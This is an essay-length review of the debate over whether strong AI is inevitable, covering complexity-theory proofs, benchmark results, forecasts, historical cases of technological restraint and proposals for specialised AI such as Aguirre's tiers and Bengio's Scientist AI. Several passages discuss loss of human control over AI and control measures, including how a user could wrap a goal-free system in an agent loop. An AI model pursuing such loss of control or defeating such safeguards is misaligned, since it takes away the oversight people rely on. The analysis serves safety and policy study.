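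In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap between the proof and its conclusion. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a learning method has to cope with samples from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr Ingenia needs a method that copes with only one distribution, that of human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle, so there would be no contradiction. In Guerzhoy's view, the proof establishes only that no tractable method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

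He illustrates the gap by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. Every step still applies, yet neural networks learned to classify those images in 2012, helped by a design that suits natural pictures. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is nearly as varied as data can be. With pen and paper, people can follow very complicated procedures, including encryption whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people may follow only procedures close to known ones, and that the training data could include the instructions or intermediate steps. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved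 AGI inevitable.

His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The theorem also requires a program to behave like a human, which strong AI doesn't need to do. Dr Ingenia's program fails whenever it does something no human would do, even if it does the job better. By that standard, a very good chess program would fail if it played moves no grandmaster would consider.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a reply based on evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could do this tractably, then either something wildly improbable happened here, or the widely held but unproven assumption behind such intractability results (P ≠ NP) is false. Like Chalmers's argument, this is little help in predicting how soon engineers could succeed, since evolution had a whole planet and billions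 of years.

### The claim that present methods will stall

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). In a 2022 paper he argued that intelligence needs a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learning. A large enough neural network can in principle represent a world model, so the dispute is over whether it can learn one from text alone. If that is right, training on more than text might answer LeCun's objection. LeCun plainly thinks there is a way to build intelligent machines, and he titled the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

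Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, which is closer to MYCIN's rules than neural networks are. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

Many researchers shared their doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had 24 experienced researchers prepare a report on the future of the field, and also surveyed its community. The survey (AAAI, 2025) received 475 responses, about 20 per cent of them from students. About 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*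 quotes one contributor to the report, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who thought the vast investment in scaling was misplaced.

However, 70 per cent of the respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms exist, even though 77 per cent prioritised an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

The 76 per cent figure applies only to scaling up the approaches in use when AAAI asked, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years by some new method. People at the companies with the largest models can have made up only a small part of the sample, and everyone answered before the systems of 2026 existed.

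### Two benchmarks since 2025

Scores on two of the hardest new tests rose almost to the maximum. If present methods were stalling, they should have levelled off.

People can solve every puzzle environment in the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July the foundation reported 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. It got the lower score with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model keeps in view, and the higher one with a harness that had context-management features designed by OpenAI. Only the lower score is comparable with other models' scores, but the higher one also matters to predictions of a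 stall, because it shows how much engineers can gain without changing the model.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, on 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on these and later solved the last one that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

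The first and last scores therefore come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and every fault had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the score at launch would still have been below 50 per cent.

Respondents to the AAAI survey could fairly say that the scores of 2026 systems are not due to scaling alone, since developers have also changed how they train models and what tools they give them. That would defend the survey's answer, but it would not support the claim that known methods cannot produce strong AI, because those changes are now known methods too.

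Neither benchmark measures open-ended work. In both, somebody else has chosen the task and a computer can mark the result. A scientist has to decide which question deserves a year's work, and to notice when a result is too good to be true. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

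Two papers are a small sample, and GPT-6 Astra came later. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check line by line, though OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. This work is much closer to research than any benchmark is. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, because a machine can easily check whether it is right. In most professions nobody can check a judgement that way, and a model that excels at proofs may still be poor at deciding which patient to see first or whether a company should sue.

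### When forecasters expect it

Current forecasts differ by decades. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May and reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047.

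Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked its experts about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is more than strong AI requires. Their two answers together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of such AI by 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Researchers in the 1980s overestimated it, so a precise date deserves little trust, whether early or late.

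Even so, strong AI is likely this century according to the slower of these forecasts. Most experts who doubt present methods expect someone to find better ones, so a society that wants to do without strong AI cannot rely on engineers failing to build it.

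## The case that building strong AI is a choice

Even if engineers could build strong AI, somebody would have to fund it, governments would have to allow it, and talented people would have to think it worth their time. People who see strong AI as a choice point out that these are all decisions, and that societies have decided against other technologies they were able to build.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early case for this view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped that such programs could treat patients. This appalled Weizenbaum, who argued that computers should not do certain work, such as judging a defendant or counselling a patient, even if they could.

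Weizenbaum also denied that computers had to take over as much of American life as they did. By 1976 large institutions could hardly function without them, but he thought this was because the institutions had organised themselves around computers. For instance, neighbourhoods could have run welfare programmes, with people judging each case, but governments used computers to centralise the work. A technology can become very hard to give up even if people could once have refused it.

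Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because anyone who believes it can stop feeling responsible. The excuse that someone else would build the technology anyway has the same effect. Even if it is true, it doesn't remove the builder's responsibility, just as a thief is no less guilty because someone else would have committed the theft.

But a person can be responsible for an act without being able to prevent the outcome. Weizenbaum named speech recognition as research to avoid, or at least to approach with great caution, partly because governments could use it to monitor telephone calls. Engineers developed it anyway, and nearly every phone now has it. Individuals can't stop a technology that many others want just by refusing to work on it, so the case that building strong AI is a choice has to depend on what whole professions and governments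 can decide.

### Technological determinism and social shaping

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Only the first claim implies that strong AI is inevitable. Someone could reject it and still accept the second, for example by holding that governments chose to build the roads but that cars then reshaped cities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of determinism, in which technology dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which society influences technology but technical momentum matters more. If even the weak form is right, voters have less say over technology than they think, and critics such as Dotson (2015) regard belief in determinism as antidemocratic.

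The main rival view is social shaping, which holds that people's interests and values determine which technologies they develop and in what form. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the example of companies developing new drugs because people want treatments. Sociologists often cite the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s, young men prized the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many other people thought it dangerous. Several designs competed before the lower "safety" bicycle won. This shows that riders helped to choose the design, but not that people could easily have ended up with no bicycle at all. A society that declined strong AI would be making the harder choice to go without a technology entirely.

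The historian Alex Roland, whose work Jedlička discusses, says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People also decide whether to develop the technology, and armies and companies that want to use it often pay others to develop it.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe looked for a position between determinism and social shaping. *On Technological Determinism* (Dafoe, 2015) starts from a review of 60 works, the 20 highest-ranked Google Scholar results for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals. Scholars mostly used the term to criticise other people's claims. Dafoe thought the idea deserved more serious treatment, and that both sides could be right at different scales. A historian who studies one laboratory for ten years will find quarrels, accidents and decisions that could have gone the other way, while one who compares many societies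 over several centuries will find that most of them ended up with similar weapons and industries.

Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism to explain the large-scale pattern. In this theory, competition determines which technologies spread, without technology needing a logic of its own. Societies and firms try many technologies for many reasons, and some of these make their users richer or stronger in war. Rivals then either adopt those technologies too or lose territory or customers. Eventually the technologies are everywhere, even if hardly anyone wanted the change.

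The pressure to adopt a technology is therefore strong when rivals compete hard, the technology gives a large advantage, and those who refuse it have no protection from those who adopt it. It weakens when any of these conditions is missing. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years. The restrictions did little harm because the country was at peace internally and had little contact with foreign armies. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly.

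Dafoe's account offers a better argument for inevitability than "technology cannot be stopped", but it also shows where that argument could fail. Competition favours whatever gives an advantage under the existing rules, and governments write many of those rules. Drug companies compete fiercely, but not by selling untested medicines, because regulators would ruin any company that tried. There is no world government to restrain countries in the same way, so military competition is much harder to control.

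### What researchers found in the rhetoric

If strong AI depends on choices, it matters how people come to believe it is inevitable. Several recent studies examine what people read and write on the subject. The most ambitious is *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University. They compare "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with sceptics, and argue that the two camps disagree more about history than about computers. In their view, expecting strong AI soon requires assuming that intelligence does not require biology, that the distant past is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially.

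The long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how much depends on the last assumption. Modis believes that anything subject to competition follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Kurzweil accepts this for single technologies, but he thinks each one gives way to a steeper successor, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Early on, an exponential curve and an S-curve look almost the same, so past data alone can't easily show which one progress is following. Some of Modis's own forecasts have failed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

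Fisher and Severini also describe how surveys can make a bold belief look like a well-supported estimate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But only 31 per cent of the people approached for the more recent survey replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Many of them may already have shared Kurzweil's views. As evidence against Kurzweil's view, Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so that each advance takes more researchers than the one before.

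Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all three assumptions, which nobody can be. That is a fair criticism of Kurzweil. It is much weaker against a forecaster who says only that strong AI is likely, because that claim doesn't need a theory of all history. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath rose steeply after Fisher and Severini wrote, and they are evidence about AI however technology has progressed since the Stone Age. Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that facts about the technology can hardly settle the dispute.

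In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely compared two essays by AI company leaders from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He found that both writers distance themselves from prophecy but then prophesy, present AI as the next step in human progress, mention risks without letting them change the forecast, and make companies like their own seem necessary without discussing those companies' commercial interests.

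Altman's essay fits this description well. He moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age", as if each followed from the one before. He sums up decades of research in the words "deep learning worked", which leave out the people who chose to fund it and the rival methods they passed over. The evidence from Amodei's essay is weaker. In the passage on historical direction that Barkett quotes at most length, Amodei says that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably", and that AI could speed this up. This is a claim about where AI might take people, not about whether anyone could stop it, although Amodei did write in 2026 that nobody could.

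Barkett chose two essays of the same kind and had no comparison group, such as essays by the heads of drug or energy companies. His study therefore can't show whether the moves are specific to AI companies or common among executives with a product to sell. He acknowledges that he studied the essays' content and not whether readers believe them.

Policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany also describe AI as inevitable and disruptive, though the four governments want different things from it (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022, cited in Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears that AI will kill everyone, the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed up its development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute studies the harm it does today. The paper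 says that each camp presents AI's course as fixed, but its own summaries of two of them suggest otherwise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate the work, which would make no sense if nothing could stop it. The Distributed AI Research Institute thinks that communities can refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. So it is common to describe AI as inevitable, but far from universal, even among people who think AI is extremely powerful.

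### How the belief could make itself true

Jedlička applies the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to AI. Such a prophecy is a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. Robert Merton's standard example is a sound bank that fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

Belief that strong AI is inevitable could help bring it about, and not only by spurring rival builders on. Investors who think it is certain will pay for data centres that nobody would otherwise build, and students who think so will train for the work. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that the vagueness of the promise helps, because a prediction with no clear definition or date can keep attracting money without ever failing a test. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because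 enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. More generally, the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), doubted that technology drives history but thought there are real consequences when influential people believe that it does.

None of these writers measured the effect. Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theory, Barkett leaves the effect on readers to later research, and Fisher and Severini infer the effect from the incentives. An experimenter could measure part of it fairly easily by giving some people an essay that calls AI unstoppable and others an essay with the same forecasts but no such claim, and asking both groups whether they would support a treaty. The effect on investors and ministers would be much harder to isolate, because their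 confidence rose in the same years as the models improved, and better models may explain both the confidence and the spending.

The belief that strong AI is inevitable can also fail to bring it about. Strong AI has to be possible in the first place, and some people who expect it try to prevent it. Confident predictions of inevitability have failed before. In 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist who planned to clone human beings, said, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, found the remark in the back issues of *Wired*, along with a similar one about all technology by Andy Grove of Intel.

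### Four cases of restraint

Human cloning had seemed close since 1996, when researchers near Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and many countries later banned the practice. Nearly thirty years after Seed spoke, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. A company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced one in 2002 but never offered proof. Lack of skill no longer fully explains this, since biologists in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

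However, few people ever wanted to clone anyone. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says that no one has really suggested a good reason for it. Opponents of cloning agree that it is on no respectable research agenda, and The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* cites polls that consistently show overwhelming public opposition. A clinic could probably hide a cloned pregnancy, because it would look like any other. But a scientist who wanted fame would have to reveal it, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did in 2018 with the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and he went to prison. His case shows that a widely shared norm may not stop every individual but can survive a violation.

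Biological weapons attracted governments more strongly, because they could kill very large numbers of people cheaply. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning their development and stockpiling came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and vaccine laboratories need much of the same equipment. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to the British, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

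As far as anyone has established, the United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons for more than half a century. The Soviet Union signed an agreement to give them up but never complied, and it cheated on a huge scale for well over a decade. This is the clearest warning in this history for anyone who wants a treaty on strong AI. The cheating gained the Soviet Union little, because biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needs them. A government that broke a treaty to build strong AI might gain far more.

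In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous bacteria. The incentive to proceed was strong, since the technique promised major discoveries and, before long, profitable drugs. Violations would have been fairly easy to notice, because only a limited number of laboratories could do the work and they wanted to publish it. Biologists seem to have kept to the pause, but it lasted only until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on conditions for restarting most of the work. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

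This is a good precedent for slowing a technology down, but not for giving one up. The biologists agreed to wait because they expected to resume, and evidence that the work was safe gave them a reason to do so. A similar pause on strong AI might end just as quickly if early tests went well, even if the worst dangers came only with more capable systems.

Mirror life is the newest case. Many molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known organisms share one handedness for their proteins and one for their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and they recommended that nobody create one. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make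 those without a living mirror organism, so the incentive to build one is modest. A secret project would be hard to tell apart from ordinary work on mirror molecules. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) argued in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the controversy over a ban calls for a more nuanced public discussion of that earlier work. The restraint has lasted less than two years, and nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time.

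In these cases, restraint lasted longest where few people wanted the technology, and failed where a government wanted it badly and outsiders could not inspect its laboratories. The incentive to build strong AI is powerful and the work resembles ordinary business, so most of these precedents are less encouraging than they first appear.

### The longer record of technologies that nobody pursued

Other researchers have looked for many more cases than these four. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that people pursue very few of the technologies they could. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much of medicine. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although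 the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. Penicillin shows that a huge potential benefit does not automatically attract money. But penicillin was easy to neglect because few people understood how valuable it would be, whereas many people today understand how valuable strong AI could be.

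Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need further study. He describes some in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, and the physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because history books say much more about weapons that exist than about those that nobody built. When people hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked.

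Sometimes that assumption is right, which is the main weakness of such lists. Maas includes electric cars, which he says lost ground to petrol cars after 1900 partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. But electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range, so engineering may explain most of the change. He also includes a ten-year American military programme to develop "machines that think", which the Pentagon cut back in the early 1990s to spend the money on more practical computing. This shows that funders can turn away from ambitious AI, though they did so out of disappointment, not caution. Maas's later essay *No True Scotland* defends counting even premodern societies as evidence. That is reasonable if the claim is that societies have taken different paths, but a modern industrial economy is a much better guide to how competition would affect a ban now.

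AI Impacts has tried to separate restraint from mere lack of interest. It defines a "resisted technological temptation", in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, as a case in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. It has investigated three cases closely, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of the value forgone:

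| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet artificially (geoengineering) | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in one American case, later elsewhere |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | 1974 |

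In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) argues from the three cases that social norms were powerful, especially where regulations backed them. A drug company that had broken the rules by infecting volunteers might have lost its standing in medicine and even gone out of business. Ethics boards also have an incentive to refuse trials, because people blame them for a trial that goes wrong but rarely for a vaccine that arrives late.

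Restraint can also reinforce itself. Engineers normally learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them. Nuclear power followed that pattern until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and the plants became more expensive and less attractive. A similar effect could help sustain a ban on strong AI, because companies would learn less without customers using their models. But scientific taboos can collapse quickly. Geoengineering was a disreputable subject until Paul Crutzen, an eminent climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

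### Whether AI's rewards are too large to refuse

The usual reply is that none of these technologies offered anything like the rewards of strong AI. Amodei expects AI to bring in trillions of dollars a year, and governments expect military power as well. If people refused technologies only when the rewards were small, the precedents are weak evidence that they would refuse strong AI.

The reply is wrong about total benefit, because geoengineering and faster vaccines might each have been worth trillions. But it also matters who would have received the money. Everyone on Earth would share the benefits of a cooler climate, so a company couldn't charge for them as it could for the use of a strong AI. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation, and he expects builders to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power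 or geoengineering. A commenter on the LessWrong post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that they can also capture it sooner, since a company can train and sell an AI system within a year, while a nuclear plant takes far longer to pay for itself. Maas likewise notes that technologies people gave up often had no profitable uses during development, while AI has many.

People who think building strong AI is a choice can answer that how much it would earn depends partly on the law. Suppose that strong AI could earn a trillion dollars a year on an open market, and that countries with 80 per cent of that market made it illegal to sell or use. Only $200 billion a year could then be earned legally, and investors would risk losing that too if other countries joined the ban. Illegal sales would be much harder to hide than street drug deals, because a company would be selling the labour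 of an artificial workforce to thousands of firms.

This answer is much stronger for companies than for armies, because a government that wants strong AI for weapons or intelligence needs no customers. Grace has another answer that applies to both. If strong AI would probably destroy its builders, it is worth less than nothing to them, and they have no reason to build it. But this would deter only builders who believed it, and many think they can control what they make.

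The hardest part of the reply to answer is that even a few violations might defeat a ban. Korzekwa points out that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one. With AI, a single system might endanger everyone. The nuclear weapons programmes that governments abandoned count as successes for restraint, but nine countries have the bomb. If nine countries built strong AI despite a ban, most people would say the ban had failed.

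## The case for stopping at specialised systems

Supporters of specialised AI think people would lose little by going without strong AI, which would make a ban easier to agree on and less tempting to break. Most of what people want from AI is fairly specific, such as new medicines, better forecasts, earlier diagnoses and cheaper engineering. On this view, systems that know only one field, or that know a great deal but leave the decisions to people, can provide nearly all of it. The gravest dangers come from systems that combine broad ability with freedom to act, so a society could ban those systems and keep most of the benefits.

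The claim about danger covers only AI that escapes human control. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic could use a system that was limited to virology and never acted on its own. A society that stopped at specialised systems would still have to keep such tools away from people who would misuse them.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

When Joy called for relinquishment in 2000, he was worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030 and thought intelligent robots would soon make evolved copies of themselves.

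Joy considered and rejected defences such as the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to protect the living world from runaway nanomachines with a kind of artificial immune system. He objected that the immune system could malfunction and attack the living world. The only realistic alternative he saw was "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy did not want to abandon whole fields. He thought that rice with built-in vitamin A, for example, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But giving up only part of a field requires inspectors who can tell forbidden work from permitted work. Joy thought this had been easier with nuclear weapons, because military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate and radioactivity is easy to measure. For the newer technologies, he expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, which companies would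 resist to protect their secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Joy was encouraged that the United States had renounced biological weapons. In his account, the country realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily. AI models are similar in that training one can be very expensive, but anyone who obtains the finished weights can copy them for almost nothing.

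*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published that May, called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already considered these issues in depth. Joy also said little about what to build instead, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to apply his essay to AI. Others described what to build but saw no need to stop anything. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote for Project Syndicate that successors to expert systems would bring cheap legal advice and credible medical advice to many more people. She considered AGI a pipe dream, so she had no reason to ask anyone to give it up. Four more recent proposals describe both what to build and what to leave out.

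### Aguirre: no more than two of three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is highly autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision, as a self-driving car does. It is highly general if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, as GPT-4 did. It is highly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in this sense, although it can do nothing else.

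Aguirre thinks people can manage systems with one or two of these properties. He considers all three together dangerous because that combination makes people so effective, and a machine that had it could replace them. He imagines a research hospital where a full AGI reads every new paper, designs treatments, runs the clinical trials and schedules the staff. Under his proposal, the hospital could still have a very capable model that answers any question a doctor asks, and separate programs for scanning images or planning shifts, but not a single system that runs everything by itself.

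His rules become stricter with each property:

- A system that is weak in all three needs no permission.
- With one strong property, it may need an approved safety case before release, depending on its use. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low.
- With two, the developer must register it before training and submit it to independent audits, and the safety case becomes compulsory.
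- With all three, the government must approve the developer's safety plan before training begins. Before release, the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and include an off-switch that nobody can remove.

Aguirre would ban outright only models that exceed a cap on computing power. Below the cap, his plan allows AGI in principle but demands guarantees that he thinks nobody can give today. He would also make developers liable for any harm such a system caused, even if they had not been careless, and executives personally liable for gross negligence. He hopes companies would then choose not to build it. He leaves open the possibility that humanity will decide to build it later, with a better understanding of how to control it.

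The boundary between systems with two of the properties and systems with all three is hard to maintain. Aguirre admits in a footnote that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous, so his definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could "easily" adapt to carry out long tasks. When he wrote, most general-purpose models were still poor at such tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which can operate a computer, probably counts as strong in all three properties. If so, adopting his rules now would mean withdrawing a product that people already use until its developer could supply the required guarantees, which is politically much harder than declining to build one.

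### Bengio: understanding without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, would keep the most capable AI systems general but remove autonomy from nearly all of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Removing any one of these should prevent most loss-of-control disasters. The paper's proposed design, Scientist AI, has no goals and can act only by giving answers, so if one safeguard fails, the other remains.

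Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, takes in observations and generates theories of what caused them, each with a probability. The second, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and calculates how likely that answer is to be true. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and two theories fit the evidence. The first has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90 per cent chance that the drug will work. The second has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20 per cent chance. The system combines them:

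0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

It reports 69 per cent and does nothing further. (The numbers are invented.)

Bengio and colleagues explain why Scientist AI would have no goals by comparing it with other programs. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to match its data has none, but it acquires a preference if its developers penalise mistakes about one kind of image twice as heavily. A language model trained only to predict human text has no goals either, though developers usually give it some by training it further on people's ratings of its answers. Scientist AI should resemble the classifier trained only to match its data. Each question has one correct probability given the evidence, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world.

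Even an honest forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If the system announced that a candidate had a 90 per cent chance of winning, some voters might stay at home. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have it calculate the probability as if its forecast would have no effect. They also want the system to separate what people have written from what is true, since a thousand web pages praising a remedy are better evidence that people praise it than that it works.

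This is a research plan, and much of it depends on training that gets close to the ideal. Real training only approximates the correct probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the errors might introduce goals. A user could also turn even a perfect Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some aim, carrying it out and reporting the result. A simple program could automate this loop. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to block answers that are too likely to lead to harm, and they say that laws and treaties would also be necessary. The designers therefore cannot permanently rule out agency for everybody, and every user has to keep choosing not to turn the system into an agent.

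Scientist AI is also a strange choice for someone who wants specialised systems, since it is supposed to understand almost everything. Its three intended uses are speeding up science, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping people build superintelligence more safely. Bengio and colleagues separately discuss narrow agents, such as self-driving cars or robots that run drug experiments. They think these agents might be safe enough if both their knowledge and their permitted actions stay within one field, although several of them could still work together in ways their owners did not intend.

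### Drexler: many services and no general agent

Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology had alarmed Joy, wrote about AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The AI industry mostly produces systems for particular tasks, and he expected it to reach superhuman performance the same way, a result he called Comprehensive AI Services. He thought people were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single mind that learns to do everything.

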